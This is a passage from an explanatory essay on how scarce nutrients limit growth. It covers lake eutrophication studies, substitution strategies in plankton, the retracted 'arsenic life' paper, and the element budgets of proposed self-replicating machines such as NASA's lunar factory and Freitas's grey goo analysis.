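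Many of the worst modern blooms consist of cyanobacteria that cannot fix nitrogen. *Microcystis*, which produces toxins in Lake Erie and in Lake Taihu in China, has to take its nitrogen from the water. Paerl and colleagues also point out that nitrogen left in a river can cause blooms further downstream, for example in the Gulf of Mexico. That is a reason to control nitrogen even if the lakes upstream would not benefit.

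Both sides have used Lake 227 as evidence. Scott and McCarthy (2010), in *Nitrogen fixation may not balance the nitrogen pool in lakes*, reported that the lake's total nitrogen and chlorophyll fell after nitrogen fertilization stopped in 1990. The mass of algae also declined clearly from 1997 to 2005. They concluded that nitrogen fixation had not made up for the missing fertilizer, and that managers could reduce eutrophication by controlling nitrogen along with phosphorus.

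The chlorophyll result is weak evidence because algae short of nitrogen contain less chlorophyll, so chlorophyll can fall without a loss of algae. The decline in algal mass is stronger evidence, but it covers only nine years of a very variable record, beginning just after the pike experiment.

Higgins, Paterson and colleagues (2018), in *Biological Nitrogen Fixation Prevents the Response of a Eutrophic Lake*, extended the record to 2013 and found that the mass of algae had not declined since 1990 and was still about 20 times that of four unfertilized lakes nearby. Nitrogen fixation had doubled since nitrogen fertilization stopped, and from May to October it supplied 72 to 86% of the new nitrogen entering the surface water. Nitrogen and phosphorus were both somewhat scarce in spring, but once the cyanobacteria became dominant, phosphorus was the main shortage for the rest of the summer.

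The longer record is better evidence, so Scott and McCarthy probably saw a temporary dip. They were right that the lake's store of nitrogen had shrunk, from about 1,200 micrograms per litre in the 1980s to about 800 after 1999. Lake 227 seems to depend on its cyanobacteria to bring in new nitrogen every summer, and so far they have brought in enough.

In Lake Müggelsee, a shallow lake in Berlin, nitrogen fixation did not increase to compensate for a drop in nitrogen, as it had in Lake 227. Shatwell and Köhler (2018), in *Decreased nitrogen loading controls summer cyanobacterial blooms without promoting nitrogen‐fixing taxa*, followed the lake for 37 years, during which the nitrogen entering it fell by 79% and the phosphorus also fell. The nitrogen fixers' share of the summer plankton fell from 36% to 14%, total fixation did not change, and the cyanobacteria declined. Shatwell and Köhler concluded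 that cutting only phosphorus would have worked less well.

According to IGB, a freshwater research institute in Berlin, the lake's sediment releases a lot of phosphorus in summer while nitrogen escapes into the air, as is typical of shallow lakes. But because phosphorus and nitrogen inputs fell together, the effect of nitrogen is harder to isolate than in Lake 227.

Recent experiments have strengthened the case that nitrogen limits algal growth in shallow, eutrophic water. *Experimental evidence of the role of nitrogen for eutrophication* (2024) describes a five-year study in mesocosms (large outdoor tanks or enclosures that imitate a lake), in which changes in the nitrogen supply had major effects on the mass of algae. *Nitrogen fixation may not alleviate stoichiometric imbalances that limit primary production* (2025) reports that nitrogen did not measurably build up in mesocosms over three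 years. Fixation exceeded denitrification only in the tanks that received the least nitrogen.

These studies lasted long enough to avoid the main objection to bottle tests, though a tank still lacks a lake's depth and surrounding land. They also contradict the idea that eutrophic lakes gradually store up enough nitrogen to match their phosphorus. They are compatible with what happens in Lake 227, where cyanobacteria make up the nitrogen shortage each year.

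The dispute therefore remained open in 2025. The Lake 227 experiment was still running, according to *Eutrophication and Warming Drive Algal Community Shifts in Synchronised Time Series* (2025). Nearly everyone accepts that cutting phosphorus has restored many lakes, but researchers disagree about how many others, especially shallow ones, would recover faster or further if managers also cut nitrogen.

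### Phosphorus stored in the sediment

The recovery of Lake Washington, beside Seattle, is one of the best known. As the city grew, it discharged more sewage into the lake, and algae multiplied. The ecologist W. T. Edmondson persuaded the city to send its sewage to Puget Sound instead, then tracked the lake's recovery.

The diversion removed nitrogen as well as phosphorus, so the recovery alone did not show which input had limited the algae. But the algae declined in direct proportion to the phosphorus, and unused nitrate accumulated in the water, which suggests that nitrogen was not limiting.

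Schindler describes Little Mere, a shallow lake in England, as an apparent exception to this pattern of recovery. Twelve years after phosphorus inputs fell, researchers could detect no reduction in algae. Phosphorus in the water remained high, apparently because the sediment kept releasing it.

During the years of pollution, dead algae and other particles carry phosphorus to the bottom, where it builds up in the sediment. Iron can hold it there as long as oxygen is present. When the oxygen runs out, the iron dissolves and releases the phosphorus. Sulfide can also release it by binding the iron. In shallow eutrophic lakes with little iron, up to 90% of the phosphorus that enters the water in summer can come from the sediment.

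Suppose sewage treatment cuts the phosphorus entering a lake from 10 tonnes a year to 2, but the sediment holds 50 tonnes and releases a tenth of what remains each year. In the first year the water receives 7 tonnes, 5 of them from the sediment. Ten years later it still receives 3.7 tonnes a year, and twenty years later 2.6. If some of the released phosphorus settles back into the sediment, the decline takes longer.

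In a review of 35 lakes that Schindler cites, most took 10 to 15 years to reach a new steady state after phosphorus inputs fell. The main cause of the delay seemed to be phosphorus released from the sediment. Soil can store phosphorus too. Where farmers have spread more manure than their crops need, run-off can stay rich in phosphorus for decades.

Schindler had been more optimistic in 1974, when he suggested that phosphorus control might solve eutrophication "simply and swiftly". The sediment in Lake 227 retained its phosphorus even without oxygen, and Lake 304 recovered within a year. But Lake 304 had been fertilized for only two years, while many polluted lakes had received sewage for decades.

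A lake can also hold so much phosphorus that losing some of it does not reduce algae. In Rostherne Mere, another English lake, phosphorus fell at least threefold without a matching fall in algae. More than 150 micrograms per litre remained, and light was probably the limiting input. Schindler and colleagues report in their 2016 review that algae in eight recovering lakes did not respond until total phosphorus fell below a threshold, usually about 50 micrograms per litre.

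Engineers can shorten the delay by locking the phosphorus into the sediment. At Lake Gross-Glienecker in Germany, they added iron and bubbled oxygen into the deep water. Phosphorus fell rapidly from 500 micrograms per litre to between 30 and 40, and average chlorophyll fell from 49 micrograms per litre to 6.5.

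## How organisms get round a shortage, and where they fail

In the minimum formula, supplies and requirements are fixed, but organisms can change both. They can lower a requirement by using another element for the same job, or by building less of the machinery that contains the scarce one. They can also raise the available supply, as nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria do in lakes, or store atoms and reuse them. Each of these methods uses energy or another element, or slows growth.

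### Substitution

In photosynthesis, electrons pass along a chain of proteins, many of which contain iron. Ferredoxin, a small protein with two iron atoms, carries electrons away from the end of the chain. Marine plankton may keep as much as 30 to 40% of their iron in ferredoxin, according to *Divergent functions of two clades of flavodoxin in diatoms* (Graff van Creveld, Coesel and colleagues, 2023). When iron is short, many species replace ferredoxin with flavodoxin, which does the same job using an organic molecule, flavin mononucleotide, instead of iron.

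The benefit of substitution depends on how much of the scarce element the replaced job uses. If a fraction $f$ of the requirement $q$ goes to a job that another material can do, full substitution lowers the requirement to $(1-f)q$, and the same supply then supports $1/(1-f)$ times as much growth. For ferredoxin, $f$ is at most about 0.4, so replacing it with flavodoxin could let a cell's iron support up to about 1.7 times as much growth.

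Flavodoxin's main drawback is that it works more slowly, because it is a less efficient carrier. It also requires phosphorus, since each flavin mononucleotide contains one phosphorus atom. That hardly matters in the iron-poor regions of the ocean. At the Redfield ratio and 10 iron atoms per million carbon atoms, plankton contain about 940 phosphorus atoms for every iron atom, so they gain much more than they lose by using one phosphorus atom to save two iron atoms.

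*Iron metabolism strategies in diatoms* found a flavodoxin gene in 70 of 82 diatom species. Graff van Creveld and colleagues distinguish two families of flavodoxin in diatoms, and only one seems to replace ferredoxin, so having a flavodoxin gene is not enough. In two species that have both families, iron shortage raised the activity of a gene from the family that seems to replace ferredoxin, 5.3-fold in one species and 9.5-fold in the other, and left the other family unchanged.

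The diatom *Thalassiosira pseudonana* has only the other kind of flavodoxin. Iron shortage increased the activity of its gene too, but disabling the gene didn't make the cells cope any worse with the shortage. With or without a working gene, cultures reached about 400,000 cells per millilitre when short of iron and about 3 million with plenty. Hydrogen peroxide killed the disabled cells more easily, so this flavodoxin probably protects against oxygen damage instead.

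Cells that can replace ferredoxin with flavodoxin when iron is scarce also switch back quickly when it returns. *Molecular and physiological acclimation to low light and iron scarcity* reports that in the oceanic alga *Pelagomonas calceolata*, flavodoxin gene activity fell within 15 minutes of adding iron and reached its normal level for iron-rich conditions within three hours. That would make sense if ferredoxin is the better protein whenever a cell has enough iron to make it.

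Some organisms can also replace phosphorus in their cell membranes, which contain a lot of it. *Sulfolipids dramatically decrease phosphorus demand by picocyanobacteria in oligotrophic marine environments* (Van Mooy, Rocap and colleagues, 2006) reported that the plankton as a whole in the North Pacific Subtropical Gyre, a vast area of nutrient-poor water, used 18 to 28% of the phosphate they took up to make membrane lipids. But *Prochlorococcus*, the most common photosynthesizer there, mostly made a lipid that contains sulfur and sugar instead of phosphate. Van Mooy's later paper, *Phytoplankton in the ocean use non-phosphorus lipids in response to phosphorus scarcity*, found the same kind of substitution among phytoplankton more generally in waters where phosphate is scarce. *Lipid remodelling is a widespread strategy in marine heterotrophic bacteria* found it in many marine bacteria that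 do not photosynthesize.

The table applies the $1/(1-f)$ rule to these cases. The cell figure for phosphorus comes from *Phosphorus-Induced Lipid Class Alteration Revealed by Lipidomic and Transcriptomic Profiling*.

| Element and job | Share of the element used for the job | Growth from the same supply after full substitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iron in ferredoxin | Up to 30–40% | Up to 1.4–1.7 times |
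| Phosphorus in a cell's membrane lipids | 10–20% | 1.1–1.25 times |
| Phosphate used for membrane lipids by the North Pacific plankton | 18–28% of uptake | 1.2–1.4 times |

None of these substitutions would double growth, which would require the replaceable job to use half of the element.

The replacement lipids add little demand for other scarce nutrients. Sulfur is plentiful in seawater. Some algae also make betaine lipids, which contain nitrogen, but so does the phospholipid they mainly replace. The change takes time. *Lipidomics of Thalassiosira pseudonana under Phosphorus Stress Reveal Underlying Phospholipid Substitution Dynamics* found that starved cells first used up the phosphorus they held outside their lipids, then stopped making phospholipids. They broke down few of the old ones, so the amount per cell fell mainly because dividing cells split what was left between their daughter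 cells.

Other substitutions replace one scarce metal with another. The diatom *Thalassiosira weissflogii* has several versions of carbonic anhydrase, a bicarbonate-converting enzyme that usually contains zinc. One version naturally uses cadmium and can exchange it for zinc, as Alterio, Langella and colleagues (2015) describe in *Cadmium-Containing Carbonic Anhydrase CDCA1 in Marine Diatom Thalassiosira weissflogii*. Another can use cobalt, according to *A new widespread subclass of carbonic anhydrase in marine phytoplankton*. The cell can therefore use any of three metals for the same reaction, but all three are scarce in the open ocean, and cadmium is toxic to most organisms. Some diatoms may similarly use the copper-containing protein plastocyanin in place of one that contains iron. According to *Metabolic Innovations Underpinning the Origin and Diversification of the Diatom Chloroplast*,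 nobody has confirmed where in the diatom cell plastocyanin works.

### Thrift

A cell can also keep the same design but make less of the part that needs the most of the scarce nutrient. Photosynthesis uses two large protein complexes in series: photosystem II, which contains 2 iron atoms, and photosystem I, which contains 12. The diatom *Thalassiosira oceanica*, which tolerates iron shortage extremely well, can reduce its photosystem I relative to photosystem II, according to *The Transfer of the Ferredoxin Gene From the Chloroplast*.

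Suppose a cell starts with equal numbers of photosystems I and II, which takes 14 iron atoms per pair. Halving its photosystem I cuts this to 8 atoms per original pair, saving 43% of the iron in its photosystems. Each remaining photosystem I must then handle more electrons, so the cell probably has less spare capacity in bright light.

In Droop's chemostats, *Skeletonema* growing at about a quarter of its fastest rate held only a quarter to a third as much vitamin B12 per unit of cell volume as it did at its fastest. The same amount of vitamin therefore supported three to four times as much cell material. Both this gain and the loss of speed are much bigger than for any of the substitutions in the table.

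When phosphate is short, the small green alga *Micromonas pusilla* contains far less phosphorus per cell and appears to replace phospholipids with sulfolipids, as *Growth on ATP Elicits a P-Stress Response in the Picoeukaryote Micromonas pusilla* reports. It also takes up more phosphate and uses phosphorus from dissolved organic matter.

### Acquisition

Much of the phosphorus in seawater is in organic molecules that cells cannot take up whole. Many microbes make phosphatases, enzymes that cut phosphate off these molecules. *Micromonas* can grow with ATP, an energy-carrying molecule with three phosphate groups, as its phosphorus source. To get iron, many bacteria release siderophores, small molecules that bind iron tightly, and then take them up with the iron attached.

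These methods raise the available supply $S_j$ without changing the requirement. If only a tenth of an element is in a usable form, making the rest usable could raise the ceiling tenfold. But acquisition cannot raise the ceiling beyond what the total amount allows, and one organism's methods can make the element less available to others. Graff van Creveld and colleagues used this effect to starve their diatoms of iron. They added desferrioxamine B, a siderophore from soil bacteria, which left the iron in the water but made it hard for the diatoms to take up. Within three to six days, the cells' photosynthesis was less efficient.

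A cell must use energy, carbon and nitrogen to make these molecules, and in open water many of them drift away before the cell gains anything from them. Common phosphatases contain zinc or iron, so a cell short of those metals may be unable to free the phosphate it needs. A cell that puts more effort into getting one nutrient has less for the others, which is why adaptation tends to even out shortages in Gorban's paradox.

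### Storage and recycling

Storing a nutrient helps when the supply comes in bursts, though the spare vitamin in Droop's fast-growing *Skeletonema* would last for only about two doublings. Taking up the extra nutrient also uses energy, which is wasted if the shortage never comes.

Recycling can go much further because the same atom can pass through many cells. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the atoms in dead or eaten cells returns to growing cells each time. One atom then supports one round of growth, plus $\rho$ of a second, plus $\rho^2$ of a third, and so on:

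$$1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If half the atoms return, each supports 2 rounds of growth on average. If 90% return, each supports 10.

In the SERIES iron experiment, about 60% of the carbon that sank past 50 metres returned to the water before it reached 100 metres. If iron returned in the same proportion and mixing brought all of it back to the light, each iron atom would support 2.5 rounds of growth. The real figure for that layer is probably lower, since iron sticks to sinking particles and not all the water mixes back up. Recycling nearer the surface would raise the number of rounds.

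Recycling increases total growth over time, but not the maximum amount of plankton alive at once. A lake with enough phosphorus for 100 tonnes of algae can produce 1,000 tonnes over a summer, but it can never hold more than 100 tonnes at once because each atom can be in only one cell at a time. The next round of growth must wait until cells die and release what they contain.

### A bacterium that seemed to live on arsenic

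Many of these substitutions replace an element in one or two proteins or in the membrane. In December 2010, Felisa Wolfe-Simon and her colleagues claimed in *Science* that GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake in California, could make a far more general substitution, using arsenic in place of phosphorus even in its DNA. Arsenic sits directly below phosphorus in the periodic table, and arsenate, its compound with four oxygen atoms, closely resembles phosphate.

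The team had grown GFAJ-1 in a medium with 40 millimoles of arsenate per litre and no added phosphate. The cells did not grow when the arsenate was left out. The team estimated from DNA samples that arsenic had replaced about 4% of the phosphorus. But the medium contained 3 to 4 micromoles of phosphate per litre as an impurity, which critics thought could be enough for moderate growth.

Reaves, Sinha and colleagues tested the claim in *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (2012), using bacteria that the original team had supplied. The cells did not grow in the published recipe, even with plenty of phosphate, until the researchers added a little of the amino acid glutamate. The cells then grew well, and arsenate made no difference to their growth, whereas phosphate did. Cultures reached about 2 million cells per millilitre with only the 0.5 micromoles of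 phosphate per litre present as an impurity, and 200 million with 1,500 micromoles.

That leaves the original result without a full explanation. Reaves and colleagues suggested that the first team's arsenate may have contained an impurity that had the same effect as the glutamate, but they did not have that arsenate to test.

Their tests of the DNA were more decisive. Arsenate bonds in DNA should break in water, so they purified the DNA and stored it for two months. It stayed in long pieces, so any such bonds were at least 25,000 links apart, whereas a 4% replacement would put one every 25 links.

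This test would miss arsenate bonds that were unexpectedly stable, so they also cut the DNA into its building blocks and looked for arsenic with a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass. In the sample with the most DNA, a 4% replacement should have given a signal of about 122,000 counts. The sample gave 373, compared with 329 for plain water. Less thoroughly purified DNA did contain arsenate, but rinsing with water removed most of it. The arsenate had come from the growth medium and was not part of the DNA.

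A second team tested whether GFAJ-1 could grow on arsenate without phosphorus. *GFAJ-1 is an arsenate-resistant, phosphate-dependent organism* (2012) reports that it grew with 1.7 micromoles of phosphate per litre but not with less than 0.3, even with 40 millimoles of arsenate per litre. The team found a few sugars with arsenate attached, but these also formed without cells. Phosphorus was therefore still an essential input in the minimum formula, and arsenate could not replace it.

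GFAJ-1 is still remarkably good at taking up phosphate. The water held only 1.7 micromoles of phosphate per litre, and more than 23,000 arsenate ions for each phosphate ion. Scientific American's *Controversial "Arsenic Life" Bacterium Prefers Phosphorus After All* describes later work showing that the proteins that bring phosphate into bacterial cells strongly favour it over arsenate. So the bacterium survives by taking up scarce phosphate and resisting the poisonous arsenate.

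### The retraction

*Science* retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. Its editors said that the journal now retracts papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions, and that the 2011 criticisms and the two 2012 studies showed that this was one. They did not accuse anyone of fraud. In a separate post, they added that the original team had not purified the DNA enough and that the evidence pointed to contamination. Why Evolution Is True's *Science finally retracts the 2010 “arsenic life” paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon* (2025) reproduces both statements.

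All eleven surviving authors disagreed with the retraction, and ten of them signed a letter of objection. They conceded that they could have written and discussed the work more carefully, but stood by the data. They argued that disputes about what data mean are a normal part of science, and that the journal had gone beyond the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on retractions. The editors replied that those guidelines allow retraction for honest error.

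Ariel Anbar, one of the paper's authors, told Retraction Watch that the team had answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the 2012 studies had not faithfully reproduced its conditions (*After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper*, 2025). He has a point about the conditions, since Reaves and colleagues had to change the medium. But that change mostly affects the growth results and does not explain why carefully cleaned DNA contained no detectable arsenic.

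Some people who rejected the claim also opposed the retraction. The chemist Steven Benner, who had voiced doubts at NASA's 2010 press conference, told Scientific American that the paper should stay in the record as an example of how science corrects wrong results (*‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*). The disagreement over retraction is about how journals should handle honest mistakes, and it doesn't affect the evidence against arsenic in the DNA.

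### Why phosphorus is so hard to replace

Arsenate is similar enough to phosphate to enter the same reactions, but its products break down quickly. An arsenic atom is larger than a phosphorus atom and its bonds to oxygen are longer, so water can attack them more easily. Chemists estimate that half of the arsenate links in a DNA strand would break within 0.06 seconds in water at 25 °C, compared with about 30 million years for phosphate links. If 4% of the links in a 30,000-link strand were arsenate, half of those 1,200 links would break before the cell could copy the strand. Cells also tend to convert arsenate into arsenite, a more toxic form that cannot replace phosphate.

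Calculations by Jiande Gu, Jerzy Leszczynski and colleagues, reported by Chemistry World, suggested that the stacked structure of DNA could make arsenate links more resistant to water. Even if that is right, the mass spectrometer should have detected stable arsenate in GFAJ-1, and it did not.

Sulfur can replace phosphorus in membranes but not in DNA. In a sulfolipid, the sulfur group sits at the end of the molecule, where it only needs to carry a negative charge. In DNA, each phosphate must join two neighbouring units and still have a negative charge left over, which helps to protect the bonds from water. A sulfate group joined on both sides has no charge left. A cell that replaced all its phospholipids would still need 80 to 90% of its phosphorus, much of it for DNA and RNA, which no known organism can build without it.

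## Element budgets of proposed self-replicating machines

Cells need phosphorus, but engineers can choose a machine's materials. Nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw soil or rock, so this section covers only proposed designs.

A replicator has materials closure when it can obtain every material it needs from its surroundings. Otherwise, someone has to send the missing items from outside, and engineers call these vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compare them to vitamin C, which most vertebrates make but humans must get from food.

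Early studies estimated that space factories that would not copy themselves could make 90 to 96% of what they needed locally and would import the rest. Microchips are usually at the top of the import list, because making a few ounces of them requires many tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle think this problem would disappear for machines that assemble things atom by atom. A robot arm of 4 million atoms, placing a million atoms a second, could handle its own mass in four seconds, but such an arm exists only as a design.

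Importing only the vitamin parts saves a lot of cargo, but growth then depends on the supplier. A 100-tonne machine with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imports per copy. If shipments from Earth total 40 tonnes a year, the population can add at most ten machines a year, however many it already has, so growth becomes linear, as in the fixed-flow case.

### Three questions about closure

In the summer of 1980, a NASA-sponsored team sketched a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed" and use lunar soil to build another 100 tonnes of its own components each year. The team's report, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, asks three questions about any such design:

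- Can it make every kind of part it contains? (qualitative closure)
- Can it make enough of each? (quantitative closure)
- Can it make them fast enough? (throughput closure)

Qualitative closure is hard because filling one gap can open others. If the factory can't make ball bearings, the designers add a machine that can, but that machine has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires on average $m$ new kinds in the tools that make it. The full list then has

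$$1000\,(1 + m + m^2 + \dots) = \frac{1000}{1-m}$$

kinds of part. That is 2,000 if $m$ is 0.5 and 10,000 if $m$ is 0.9. If $m$ is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world's factories, taken together with their workers, do make all their own machinery, so some finite list must work. The NASA team did not know how small it could be.

Quantitative closure is the law of the minimum applied to a single copy. The factory can finish a copy only if the smallest ratio of supply to requirement, $S_j/q_j$, is at least 1. Throughput closure is the same rule for rates. If the equipment delivers $F_j$ of each material a year, the factory can build at most

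$$\min_j \frac{F_j}{q_j}$$

copies a year, and the design passes if this meets the target, which for the lunar factory was one.

The team measured each element with an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of machine:

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

Here $O_n$ is the element's share of the machine, $I_n$ is its share of the soil, and $E_n$ is the fraction that the factory extracts. An element that makes up 1% of the machine and 0.1% of the soil has a ratio of 10 if the factory extracts all of it. The same batch of soil can yield every element in turn, so the ratio for the whole machine, $R$, is the largest of the individual ratios. This is equivalent to Liebig's formula, because $1/R$ is the smallest value of $E_n I_n/O_n$, which is the amount of machine that one kilogram of soil can supply.

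### A lunar factory and lunar soil

The team calculated $R$ for three possible compositions of the factory, assuming it extracts 93% of each element from the soil of the lunar maria, the Moon's dark plains. The last column is $R$ times the mass of a 100-tonne copy.

| Assumed composition | Number of elements | $R$ for full closure | Soil per copy (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Materials used in the United States, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |
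| Simplified list of non-fuel materials, from 1968 US data | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |

Designing the factory around 18 elements instead of 84 cuts the digging about 66-fold. The figures for the longer lists may be too high, because a national economy uses many elements for goods the factory would not need to copy.

With all three compositions, the factory gets more than 90% of its mass from only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Most of the extra digging is for the last few per cent. In a shorter account of the work, Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that importing the last 5 to 10% might be cheaper.

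Because this kind of closure figure is measured by mass, it can be high even when a design is far from able to copy itself. Suppose an element makes up 0.1% of the machine and has an extraction ratio of 1,000, but the factory processes soil at a ratio of only 10. The factory then gets 1% of what it needs of that element and enough of all the others. Its closure is 99.9%, but without imports it can make only one copy for every hundred that the other materials would allow.

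The team started with a basic list for structures, electronics and magnets, then added whatever the factory would need to extract or make those materials. They checked each addition the same way until nothing new appeared. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 other process chemicals. One of these chemicals was hydrofluoric acid, which would dissolve the soil so that the factory could separate its metals. Because the acid attacks ordinary pipes and tanks, the team also had to consider special steels and wax or plastic linings.

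For its detailed plan, the team chose $R$ = 40, or 4,000 tonnes of soil a year. The table below shows how much of each of six elements the factory would get at $R$ = 40 and at $R$ = 10, based on the team's soil analysis and extraction rate.

| Element | Share of soil | Yearly yield at $R$ = 40 | Yearly yield at $R$ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron | 13.2% | 491 tonnes | 123 tonnes |
| Aluminium | 6.8% | 253 tonnes | 63 tonnes |
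| Carbon | 104 parts per million | 387 kg | 97 kg |
| Hydrogen | 55 parts per million | 204 kg | 51 kg |
| Chlorine | 26 parts per million | 95 kg | 24 kg |
| Boron | 4.8 parts per million | 18 kg | 4.4 kg |

Hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine fell short. The team judged that an element with a ratio below about 10 would be too scarce for a factory that imported nothing. The factory would have to import these four or do without the chemistry and electronics that used them.

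At $R$ = 40 the yields are still small, but steel typically contains 0.1% carbon or less, so 387 kilograms of carbon is enough for at least 387 tonnes of steel, far more than a 100-tonne factory could use. Hydrogen seems more likely to run short. All 204 kilograms would make only about 1.8 tonnes of water, and the factory also needs hydrogen for its acids. The design therefore depends on recycling its process chemicals with very little loss.

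The planned ratio of 40 is also slightly below the 45 that the team estimated was needed for full closure. A ratio of 40 would supply only 89% of the required amount of the hardest element to obtain. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The team did not calculate the mass of every element in every machine, which it said a rigorous proof would require. It also could not specify how to extract boron, because nobody knew enough about the Moon's boron minerals.

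The main problem with the 84-element machine would be speed. The planned mining robots weigh 4.4 tonnes together and haul 4,000 tonnes of soil a year, so they would take about 75 years to dig enough for one copy. Digging that much in a year would take about 330 tonnes of robots, more than three times the mass of the whole seed. The Moon has plenty of soil, so the scarcity of rare elements would slow replication long before it stopped it. The team estimated that such a machine would take roughly 100 to 1,000 years to replicate.

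### Machines that consume living matter

Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA report, later applied the same method to hypothetical robots smaller than a bacterium that would turn plants and animals into copies of themselves, a scenario often called "grey goo". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) takes three published designs for tiny machine parts made largely from carbon or silicon. It divides each element's share of a design by its share of either living matter or the Earth's crust, whichever is richer in it. The result is the extraction ratio, assuming perfect extraction, and shows how many times longer replication would take because of that element.

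| Element | Share of the designs | Share of living matter | Share of crust | Times longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sulfur | 3.65–7.98% | 0.197% | 0.052% | 19–41 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.77% | 0.004% | 0.030% | 0–26 |
| Nitrogen | 3.56–25.19% | 1.30% | 0.005% | 3–19 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.43% | 0.706% | 0.118% | 0–13 |
| Carbon | 19.87–57.71% | 22.9% | 0.032% | 1–3 |

Freitas concluded that sulfur was the scarcest element relative to need, and compared the machines with plankton that run short of iron. Carbon, the main material of many such designs, is among the least scarce because living matter contains so much of it.

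Each range in the table combines the three designs, but a machine has only one composition, so the next table repeats the calculation for each design separately.

| Element | Motion controller | Gas pump | Gear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sulfur | 18.5 | 40.5 | 38.9 |
| Fluorine | 25.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Nitrogen | 19.4 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Phosphorus | 0 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Carbon | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Sulfur is the limiting input for the pump and the gear, and fluorine is for the controller. The slowdowns are therefore about 41 for the pump, 39 for the gear and 26 for the controller. The low end of Freitas's sulfur range, 19, is not the overall slowdown for any of the designs, because fluorine slows the controller more than sulfur does.

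Freitas expected that a careful choice of materials could probably minimize the delays from phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine, and he described the designs behind the sulfur figure as primitive. Removing the controller's fluorine would cut its slowdown only from a factor of 26 to 19, because nitrogen would then be limiting. Removing the sulfur as well would not help unless the designer also reduced the nitrogen. With all three shortages fixed, carbon would be limiting, and replication would take 2.5 times the ideal time.

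The slowdown figures apply to replication as a whole only if gathering material takes nearly all of the replication time. If gathering would take 1% of that time on a perfectly matched food supply, making it 41 times slower would lengthen replication by 40%. If it would take half the time, replication would take 21 times as long.

Freitas's figures suggest that heat would often limit growth more than a sulfur shortage would. He took 100 seconds as a plausible basic replication time, which a sulfur shortage could stretch to a little over an hour. But building each kilogram of machine might release 100 megajoules of heat. If the machines consumed the whole biosphere while limiting the Earth's average surface temperature to about 27 °C, the last doubling would take around four months. An hour's delay would make no difference then, though it could matter earlier, when the population was too small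 to warm the planet.

The sulfur shortage could also limit the total mass of machines. If living matter were the only source, its sulfur would be enough for gas pumps totalling about 2.5% of the biosphere's mass, while its carbon would be enough for 92%. Rock also contains sulfur. Freitas estimates that an average square metre of land holds about 10 kilograms of living matter, which at his percentages contains 20 grams of sulfur. The top 1.5 centimetres of ordinary rock under the same square metre contain about as much. Machines that could dig could therefore exceed the 2.5% limit, but digging would take time and energy.

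Freitas also used the human body to stand for all living matter, which probably makes the nitrogen and sulfur shortages look milder than they would be. As he notes, most of the living matter on land is plants, especially trees. Wood consists mainly of cellulose and lignin, which contain no nitrogen or sulfur, so a machine consuming a forest would probably get much less of both. If living matter held less sulfur than the crust, the crust would become the richer source, and the sulfur slowdown would rise to between 70 and 153.

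### Machines built from air

Freitas also considered machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, all of which are in the air. The machines would float, run on sunlight and collect gas molecules that hit their surfaces. His example is 62% carbon, 28% nitrogen, 8% oxygen and 2% hydrogen. He calculated how long a machine with a radius of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) would take to collect enough of each element for one copy.

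| Element | Source | Time to collect enough for one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen | Nitrogen gas | 0.9 seconds |
| Oxygen | Oxygen gas | 0.9 seconds |
| Hydrogen | Water vapour | 20 to 6,130 seconds, depending on humidity |
| Carbon | Carbon dioxide | 12,300 seconds |

The machine collects all four elements at once, so carbon, which takes the longest to collect, limits it to one copy about every three and a half hours. A machine with a tenth of the radius would need a tenth of the time, because it has more surface area per unit of volume.

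Freitas calls these machines primarily carbon-limited. But he estimates that collecting enough sunlight would take 11,000 to 53,000 seconds, so over most of that range energy would be the slower step. Sunlight would limit the whole population once there were enough machines to block the Sun. For machines of this size, that would take about 1.4 billion tonnes of them, which would use only 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere. Growth would then change from exponential to linear.

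Finney (2000), in the mailing-list post *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, called it "pretty questionable" whether anyone could build a replicator from these four elements alone. Most moderately large designs for molecular machines included some heavier atoms, and the proposed assembly methods often used additional elements. A machine that contains no sulfur could therefore still need sulfur to make a copy.

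Of Freitas's three designs, the motion controller comes closest to using only the four elements, which make up 91.5% of its mass. The rest is silicon, sulfur and fluorine. Living cells aren't made of only those four elements either, since they all need phosphorus. Finney argued from existing designs, so he gave good reason to doubt that a machine could be made from the four elements alone, but he didn't prove it impossible.

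### Designs that keep to common elements

In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a much larger system, a colony of solar-powered machines that would spread across a desert and build more of themselves from ordinary dirt, using only ten common elements. Using only common elements keeps the extraction ratio low. An element that makes up 10% of the machine and at least 1% of the soil requires at most 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, if the machine extracts all of that element.

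Lackner and Wendt estimated that the colony could double in three to six months. At that pace it would grow a thousandfold in two and a half to five years. But they did not show full closure, so the machines might not be able to make every part that this growth requires. If they couldn't make even one of those parts, the doubling time would depend on deliveries of that part.

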